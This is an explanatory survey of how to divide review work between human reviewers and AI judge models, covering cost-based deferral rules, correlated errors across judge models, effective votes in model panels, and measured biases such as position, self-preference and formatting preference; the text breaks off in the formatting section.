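# Dividing review between human reviewers and AI models

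## The allocation problem and the errors that matter for it

Reviewing means judging existing work, such as marking an exam answer, approving a change to a program or deciding whether a paper deserves publication. People used to do nearly all of it. Language models now do a growing part, and any organisation that uses them has to decide which items a person should still review. This is the allocation problem. It involves an item, a verdict on that item, the resources each review takes and the harm each wrong verdict causes.

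A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or approves work. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context, such as the grading instructions, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The samples may be another model's answers, items of training data, the actions of an AI agent or the steps of an argument. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use "AI oversight" for two jobs that judge models do, scoring outputs and labelling training data. They say these uses have spread because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

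The other reason is volume. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting in AI research, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the organisers had to recruit over 28,000 committee members to handle them. In less than a day, an AI system reviewed the 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage, though it replaced no human reviewer. Software teams also report too little review capacity. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI code review and described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said that their organisations have AI agents review the code those agents wrote. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review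 to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year. An AI reviewer there reads nearly every change, and a person still gives the approval.

The price of a model's review varies widely with its depth. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models pick the better of two answers and paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts for language models released in 2026. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a review of a research paper cost an average of 5.8 cents. Anthropic's code reviewer, which uses a team of agents to review each change, costs an average of $15 to $25 per review. At that price a model is not obviously cheaper than a person, so a comparison needs the price of both the model's review and the person's.

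### The cost rule

The expected cost of having a particular reviewer check an item is the price of the review plus the chance of a wrong verdict multiplied by the damage it would do. The basic rule is to send the item to the reviewer with the lowest expected cost.

In an example with invented figures, a human review costs $6, a model's review costs $0.01, and a wrong verdict costs $50. Some items, such as sums, are checkable, meaning that a mechanical procedure could settle them. Others are contested and require a judgement call, which no mechanical check settles and on which competent people can differ. People err on 10% of each kind. The model errs on 6% of checkable items and 25% of contested ones.

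| Item | Reviewer | Price of review | Expected cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Model | $0.01 | $3.00 | $3.01 |
| Checkable | Person | $6.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 |
| Contested | Model | $0.01 | $12.50 | $12.51 |
| Contested | Person | $6.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 |

The model should review the checkable items, and people should review the contested ones. For 1,000 items, 200 of them contested, having people review everything would cost $11,000 and produce about 100 errors. Having the model review everything would cost $4,910 and produce 98 errors. Dividing the items this way would cost $4,608 and produce 68 errors.

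The choice of reviewer depends mainly on the gap between the two error rates. The price of the model's review hardly matters here, and even a tenfold increase would not change the choice. A human review costs $5.99 more than a model's, which is about 12% of the $50 cost of an error, so the person is worth the fee only where the model errs at least 12 percentage points more often. If an error costs $30 instead, the model becomes the cheaper reviewer of contested items too, at $7.51 against $9. Raising the cost of an error never makes the person the better choice for checkable items, because in this example the person errs more often on them. High stakes alone therefore don't justify human review, since they multiply any difference in accuracy, whichever reviewer it favors.

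Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. In Chow's version, declining has a fixed cost *c*, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error, and the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If the human reviewer above never erred, *c* would be 6/50, and the model should decide only when it is at least 88% sure. Mozannar and Sontag replace the fixed cost with an expert who also makes mistakes and may have information the model lacks. It is then best to hand over an item when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model, with any fee for the expert counted against handing it over. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends this to several experts, each with an error weight and a fixed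 fee, which gives the sum in the table.

In practice, nobody knows the two error rates for each item. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies hand-overs from one model to a second, therefore calls the ideal rule a theoretical construct. It also shows that a wrong hand-over does more harm the further apart the two error rates are. In the invented example, sending a checkable item to a person wastes $7.99, while leaving a contested one with the model wastes only $1.51. An organisation with those costs could tolerate missing some contested items, but not mistakenly sending people many checkable ones.

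The rule also assumes that human time is available at a constant price. Often the number of reviews is fixed instead, so reviewing one item means leaving out another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by multiplying the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how readily a reviewer could repair it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested the ranking on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone found nearly as many wrong answers as the full formula did. But a mechanical procedure could use the evidence to correct only about 43 of the errors found by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those found by the full formula.

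The errors in that test were artificial, and Park and colleagues set the repairability scores themselves, by type of error. In the run they break down by error type, the full formula left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence outside the 144. Those errors take the most judgement to correct. A queue that puts easy repairs first will use reviewers' time on wrong numbers, which a mechanical check might have caught anyway.

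### Random error and systematic bias

Two reviewers with the same error rate can do very different damage, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors change from one reading to the next and go in no particular direction, so they tend to cancel out in an average. Systematic bias shifts many items in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose one judge model's scores vary randomly by about a point around the right value, and another's are always half a point too high for long answers. Over 100 long answers, the first model's average will typically be off by a tenth of a point, while the second's will be off by half a point however many answers are averaged.

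The same holds for votes. If nine reviewers each err on 20% of items, independently, their majority is wrong only when at least five err on the same item, which happens about 2% of the time. With five reviewers the figure is about 6%, and with three it is 10%. If all nine share one bias and so err on the same fifth of the items, the majority errs on 20%, as a single reviewer would, and the money spent on the other eight reviews is wasted.

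The optimistic half of this calculation is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the voters' successes are statistically independent. The second assumption fails more easily than people tend to think. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but it does not make them independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. Such common causes nearly always make voters more likely to err together, since one voter's error is evidence that the circumstances were misleading, and therefore that the others were wrong too.

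Judge models have many common causes of error, including shared training data. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies used OpenAI's GPT models as judges, and 27 of those used no other model family. When a GPT model also wrote the clinical text, the review argues, the judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer and will give high marks to errors that neither can detect. The review infers this from how the models are made and does not measure how often it happens. Measurements on panels of mixed families also suggest that judges share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judge models were worth far fewer than nine independent votes.

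Asking the same model again detects only random error. Lukassen and colleagues use repetition to separate random error from bias. They send a judge the same pair of answers twice and count how often the verdict changes. Then they add a cue that should make no difference, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers, and count again. They measure bias as the changes beyond those that repetition alone produces. One of the systems they tested, Kev, is a typed decision model, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Kev repeated essentially every verdict when it received the same prompt again. A manager who looked only at consistency would have rated it the most dependable judge available, but it showed a bias in eight of twelve tests.

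*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* provides a starker example from paper reviewing, in which several models rated the same 150 papers. Jev, another typed decision model, rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher, while Anthropic's Haiku rated 7% that highly. (ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026.) Jev's leniency was systematic, since its two ratings of a paper differed in only 5% of cases. Haiku leaned towards rejection, so comparing the two models' ratings would at least have revealed a problem. Such a comparison cannot reveal errors on which all the available models lean the same way.

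Bias is also a problem for the cost rule, which adds up the damage from errors as if each error did its damage independently. If sixty wrong labels in a training set all favour the longer answer, they teach the model to write longer answers, whereas sixty scattered at random are mostly a nuisance. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a flat $50 per error gives the same total for both.

### What counts as an error

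Every error rate so far depends on there being a right answer. A sum has one, but for most judgement calls people supply the reference label, which is the answer treated as correct when measuring a reviewer's accuracy. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual procedure: several people rate each item, and the evaluators merge the ratings into one label and score the judge model by how often it agrees with those labels. "Model error" in such studies therefore means disagreement with people. Kohli, for example, counted a model as wrong whenever it departed from the majority of 100 annotators.

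Matching the human label is sometimes the right target. If the question is whether a lay reader would find an explanation helpful, the judge model stands in for the reader and only has to predict what readers think. In other cases the label hides a real dispute among the raters. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call treating merged ratings as uniquely correct the "ground-truth illusion". They re-examined three collections of human ratings that software researchers had used to test judge models. For every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus among the raters. Disagreement was greatest in a set of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change. Six people scored each message from 0 to 4, and their scores differed by at least two points on nearly half of the messages.

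Disagreement of this kind can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 of 100 competent people would accept an item and 40 would reject it. If the majority label counts as correct, a person picked at random would be wrong 40% of the time. A model with a 25% error rate on such items would do better than that, and the 10% error rate for people in the earlier example could not be right.

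A fair comparison must score people the same way as the model. He et al. do this by holding out one human rater at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest. By this measure, the best judge models from the original studies fell below the human standard overall in all three collections, and three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better. On some contested items a model had seemed to beat people, but for code summaries, a held-out person put in the model's place showed the same apparent advantage. When items are picked because certain raters disagree on them, those raters will necessarily show poor agreement, and any outsider will look good next to them.

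Guerdan and colleagues would have raters mark every rating they find reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one, which separates real ambiguity from carelessness. In their test on toxic comments with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected with ambiguity taken into account.

The 25% in the example, which makes the cost rule send contested items to people, could therefore consist of different things. Some of it may be random error, which more model reviews would reduce for a few cents. Some may be reasonable disagreement, where a person's verdict would be no more correct than the model's. Only the remainder, bias that the available models share and people do not, gives a reason to pay $6. Allocation therefore depends on where models share a bias, how to find the affected items before the verdict does damage,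 and whether people actually do better on them. They may not, if only because a person who has seen the model's verdict may accept it.

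## How often different models make the same mistakes

Two accurate judge models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their verdicts will match 82% of the time. Two independent models with 50% accuracy would match only half the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of shared mistakes, and anyone measuring shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

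### Measuring shared error

Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, does the subtraction like this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if the models made mistakes independently, which is 82% for the two models above. The result is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together.

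Goel and colleagues point out two things that this measure ignores. Two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing, and a model that barely prefers an option counts the same as one that is certain of it. Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the ratio but changes what goes into it:

observed = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

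p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over a question's options. P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option.

Suppose two fully confident models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 55 of the questions, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent. Their error consistency is 0.50 regardless of which wrong options they chose. Their CAPA is 0.52 if they chose the same wrong option on all 55 questions, and 0.22 if they never did.

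CAPA's chance term assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Real questions often have one especially plausible wrong answer, and two models that both choose it will look similar even if nothing else connects them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and estimated the chance term for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36. This is a better baseline for testing whether two particular models are unusually similar. Why two models share a mistake matters less to someone relying on one to judge the other, because a judge that chooses the same wrong answer will approve it either way.

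### Which models share errors

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average rate was 60%, compared with the one-third expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

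The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task that relies more on judgement. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated strongly, at around 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies. The researchers supplied the human ratings themselves, so some of the shared deviation could come from their own taste.

On Helm, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. The effects were closer in size on the second leaderboard, at roughly 7 points for a shared developer, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for the same difference in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the overlap in errors somewhat, but part of that reduction is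 lost if the best model is chosen from each company.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so difficulty does not seem to be the cause.

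Wrong answer keys could produce part of the trend, because good models would all give the true answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where models made rough numerical estimates. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of items as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Different models' errors still correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the data set, so the problem is not confined to multiple choice. But these were small models, which made many real errors. As models improve, faults in the key could account for a larger share of their remaining "errors".

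When one model judges another, shared errors distort the scores in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues graded models using each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge therefore marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked a right answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. The overrating was largest for models from the judge's own company.

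In a test closer to ordinary practice, Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Part of this is deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge put a small Qwen model's accuracy at 71% and a larger Llama model's at 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study cannot establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. It does show that excluding a judge's own answers from a comparison is not enough to make the comparison fair.

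### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual remedy for one judge's bias is a panel, and the usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem. It shows that when voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A judge with good average accuracy can still be right less than half the time on a particular kind of item, and if the other judges share that weakness, adding them makes the panel's verdicts on those items worse.

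Kohli measured how far a real panel falls short of what the theorem predicts. The panel's nine judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main tests, they read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each test had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference.

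Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and correlated these records for every pair of judges. In the first test, which uses a collection called MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into an effective number of votes, the number of independent reviewers who would carry as much information. The average of k equally variable measurements with a mean correlation of r has 1 + (k − 1)r times the variance it would have if they were independent. Dividing k by that factor gives:

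effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above that limit. Five judges provide 1.96 votes, so the last four together added about a fifth of a vote.

To see how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated panels whose members made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, but independently. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. RewardBench, a fourth test, involves choosing the better of two answers.

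| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Human reviewers would never see these unanimous errors if they received only the items on which judges disagree.

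Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made little difference, leaving the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. When the judges were asked to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456, the effective votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Mixing model families did not help much either. Judges from the same family correlated only 0.05 more than judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes.

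More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires reference labels, raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which needs no labels and estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, lowered the MNLI result to 70.7%. The best result from either method, on AlphaNLI, closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which weights judges by their correlations, closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but worsened the result on AlphaNLI.

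*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), a study of four systems searching company filings for debt covenants, points out that if all four miss a covenant, their outputs are the same as for a filing without one. The Dawid–Skene method therefore treats the shared error as correct. It estimated a specificity of 98% or 99% for every system, but those figures cannot be checked from the outputs alone.

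#### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same material, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the 100 available instead of using a fixed group of ten people, so the estimate doesn't account for any errors that a particular group would share because of its training or background.

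The formula also measures independence, not quality, so ten people guessing at random would count as ten full votes. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from careless errors, which are uncorrelated but not useful in themselves.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Like the previous comparison, this suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. Neither comparison measures how often a person and a model err on the same items, which an organisation needs to know before adding a person to a model's review.

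#### How far the result carries

The weakest point of Kohli's study is the reference label. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the "correct" label, so it is doubtful that the models were wrong on those items. Disputed items do not explain the whole result, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

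The finding that panels fail to beat the best judge appears to conflict with earlier work by Verga and colleagues (2024), in which panels of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli replies that this work compared panels with the average judge. Kohli's own figures are consistent with that explanation, since the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5% on MNLI. Identifying the best judge requires reference labels, so an organisation without them may reasonably use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

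*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check labels for online shopping products. It applied the same formula and got about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Judges from the same model family correlated at 0.53 and judges from different families at 0.34, a much wider gap than Kohli found, so adding a family helped more than adding a prompt.

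Differences in accuracy between models probably explain many of the cases where a panel fails to beat its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, panels of three did worse on average than their best member, and 10 points worse on a hard test. When Chen used members of similar accuracy, a panel of different models beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

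### Newer models and harder tests

Kohli's judges are now old, and they were tested only on classification and choosing between two answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested models from the second half of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges scored essays, dialogue and answers to questions against written criteria. The study also tested two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider.

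On all seven sets that used graded scales, the model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In one set of dialogue turns, agreement between judges was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the human labels was 0.39. A human rater's agreement with the other human raters was 0.36. The models were no further from the human consensus than a typical person was, but they were much closer to one another than people were, so a panel of models would look more certain than a panel of people without being more accurate.

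Rao and Callison-Burch also checked how the language models had judged the items in these sets on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The language models had given the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, about twice the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often. Human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these items, so some of the "errors" are disputable. A typical jury of these judges did not significantly outperform its most accurate member in any version of the experiment. Jev and the language models work quite differently, so adding a model with a different design does not guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

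Chen studied 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and argues that pairwise correlations are the wrong thing to measure. If every model in a pool gets an item wrong, no vote or choice among their answers can produce a correct one. The rate at which this happens therefore limits the accuracy of any system that votes on or chooses among the models' answers, and pairwise correlations do not determine that rate.

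Two panels with the same correlation between judges can have majorities that are wrong at different rates. In an invented example, three judges each err on 20 of 100 items, and each pair errs together on 10. The correlation is 0.375 for every pair, close to Kohli's figure. All three judges could be erring together on the same 10 items, which would make the majority wrong on 10. Or the three might never all err at once, so that the pairs' shared errors fall on 30 different items and the majority is wrong on 30. The Kish formula gives 1.7 votes in both cases. It is a good summary of how much information a panel carries on average, but an organisation that wants to know how often its panel will be wrong has to count the wrong majorities on labelled items.

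All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail 2.1% of the problems. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also count as a failure.

The question format also affected how often the models all failed together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, this almost never happened when the models chose from listed options, but they all got the same 10 questions wrong when they wrote their own answers. Most research on shared errors uses multiple choice, where a lucky guess can hide a gap in knowledge that the models share. Those studies may therefore understate how often models fail together on open-ended work, which is most of what reviewers read.

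### Whether a more varied panel helps

If shared errors are the problem, choosing more dissimilar judges is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much it can achieve. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

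p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Replacing one judge with a less similar but less accurate one may therefore increase the share of false claims that both accept.

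Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models with public weights, using classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall.

Choosing models by how differently they behave works a little better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou measured how differently models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, then picked panels of five models that differed most. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equal ability. The improvement costs almost nothing, but about nine-tenths of the wrong answers remain.

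Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They give both judges a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. For the models' direct answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In many of the rest, both judges had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without labels, this looks the same as a correct verdict, so an organisation can prove that its judges have made some shared errors but can never rule out shared errors.

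The correlation between models' errors can matter as much as price when deciding how to divide work between people and models. In the earlier cost example, a model erred on 25% of contested items and had a total cost of $12.51 per item, compared with $11 for a person. If nine such models made independent errors, their majority vote would be wrong on about 5% of these items, and the total cost would be roughly $2.50 per item, so it would not be worth paying for a person.

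Shared errors change that calculation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a formula that adjusts for correlation, and it predicted the accuracy of panels made of repeated samples from one judge to within 2 points. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the same formula gives a panel whose majority is wrong about 21% of the time and a cost of about $10.50, nearly the same as for the person. A somewhat higher correlation would favour the person, and a lower one would clearly favour the panel. Since 0.391 is an average over many kinds of item, an organisation would need the correlation for the particular judgements it wants reviewed.

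## Which kinds of judgement show shared model bias

The correlations in the last section average over many kinds of item and don't show the direction of the shared errors. To find it, researchers usually change an irrelevant feature of an item and see whether the verdict changes. A model bias that people don't share is a reason to pay for human review only if neither a second model nor a cheap change in procedure would remove it.

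Position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first (or second), fails that test. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers in 439 pairs and instructed every judge to ignore the order. Beyond the changes that repetition alone caused, the swap altered 37% and 21% of verdicts by two language models from 2024, but at most 6% by each of five models from 2026. The cheaper typed decision models still have the problem, and the worst of them changed 24% of its verdicts.

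Asking a judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaging the two probabilities cancels the bias from answer order. Suppose a judge adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer comes first. An answer that should get 45% gets 55% in first place and 35% in second, which averages to 45%, so it correctly loses. The extra request doubles the price, but typed decision models cost at most $0.20 per thousand verdicts.

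### AI-written and human-written work

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The drafts came from human authors and nine AI systems. In each comparison, a researcher saw two anonymous drafts on a topic they knew and chose the better one, overall and on four narrower criteria. AI drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts.

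Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to a judge model, Qwen3-235B. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Under the experts' verdicts, human drafts rated 1669 and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, rated 1449, so a human draft should win about 78% of the time. Under the judge's verdicts, human drafts rated 310 and GPT-5.2 rated 2490, so a human draft would practically never win.

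The judge could tell good AI drafts from bad ones. With the human drafts excluded, its ranking of the nine AI systems matched the experts' except for two swaps between adjacent systems. It ranked human writing low, but above two models, GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality. That is plausible, but human and AI drafts differ in many other ways, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

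The evidence on how far other models share this bias is less clear. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same overall verdict as Qwen in 75% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the experts, and their rankings of the ten sources correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.77 and 0.81. Both models may still have underrated the human drafts considerably, because a judge that ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts but put the human drafts sixth would score 0.82.

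Zhao and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a few earlier comparisons and the experts' verdicts on them to the prompt, along with research gaps that experts had identified in their own drafts. The correlations rose to 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so high that the human drafts must have ranked third or better. Llama 4 Maverick's correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. The method depends on expert verdicts, but a sample of them can serve for many later comparisons, so experts need not read every draft.

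The evidence that people judge better than models is strong for overall usefulness, where pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time. They agreed only 56% of the time on whether citations supported the claims and on which draft suggested better research. Qwen and DeepSeek agreed about 74% of the time on both questions. Zhao and colleagues interpret the models' agreement as a shared AI preference, and it may be. But the experts' verdicts on these questions are a poor standard for showing that the models were wrong, because the experts disagreed so often.

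### A model's own output

A model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The researchers took the rate at which each model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer in pairs written entirely by other models.

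Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 points above its baseline, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, 23 points below its baseline. Even models from the same company differed, as DeepSeek-V3.2 was 23 points above its baseline and DeepSeek-R1 was 10 points below.

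The weak point is the definition of equal quality, which comes from two models, although three human experts agreed with it in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. If the two models overrate one model's style, that model's answers will be worse than the supposedly equal answers they are paired with. The model would then look biased against itself when it correctly chose the other answer.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) used a different method and found a more consistent pattern. Six models scored their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared each judge's scores with the average of the other five. Models gave their own answers 0.38 points more than this average predicted. Five of the six favoured their own answers, four of them significantly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral.

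Self-preference is common, but it isn't a bias towards the same author, because each model favours its own answers. Using a different model as the judge removes most of the problem, though judges also favour models that resemble them. Yang and colleagues had each judge choose the better answer on five separate criteria and take the majority, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models that showed it strongly.

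Using a different model as the judge will not help if models prefer AI work in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Either self-preference or a bias against human drafts, like the one Qwen showed, could explain this. To tell the two apart, each model would have to compare the human work with another model's. If it still chose the AI version, a second model would not correct the bias, and a person would have to make the comparison.

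### Style, length and claimed authority

#### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour formatting. Each pair of answers had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), so the correct verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was its share of verdicts for markdown minus its share for prose, where 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose markdown. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

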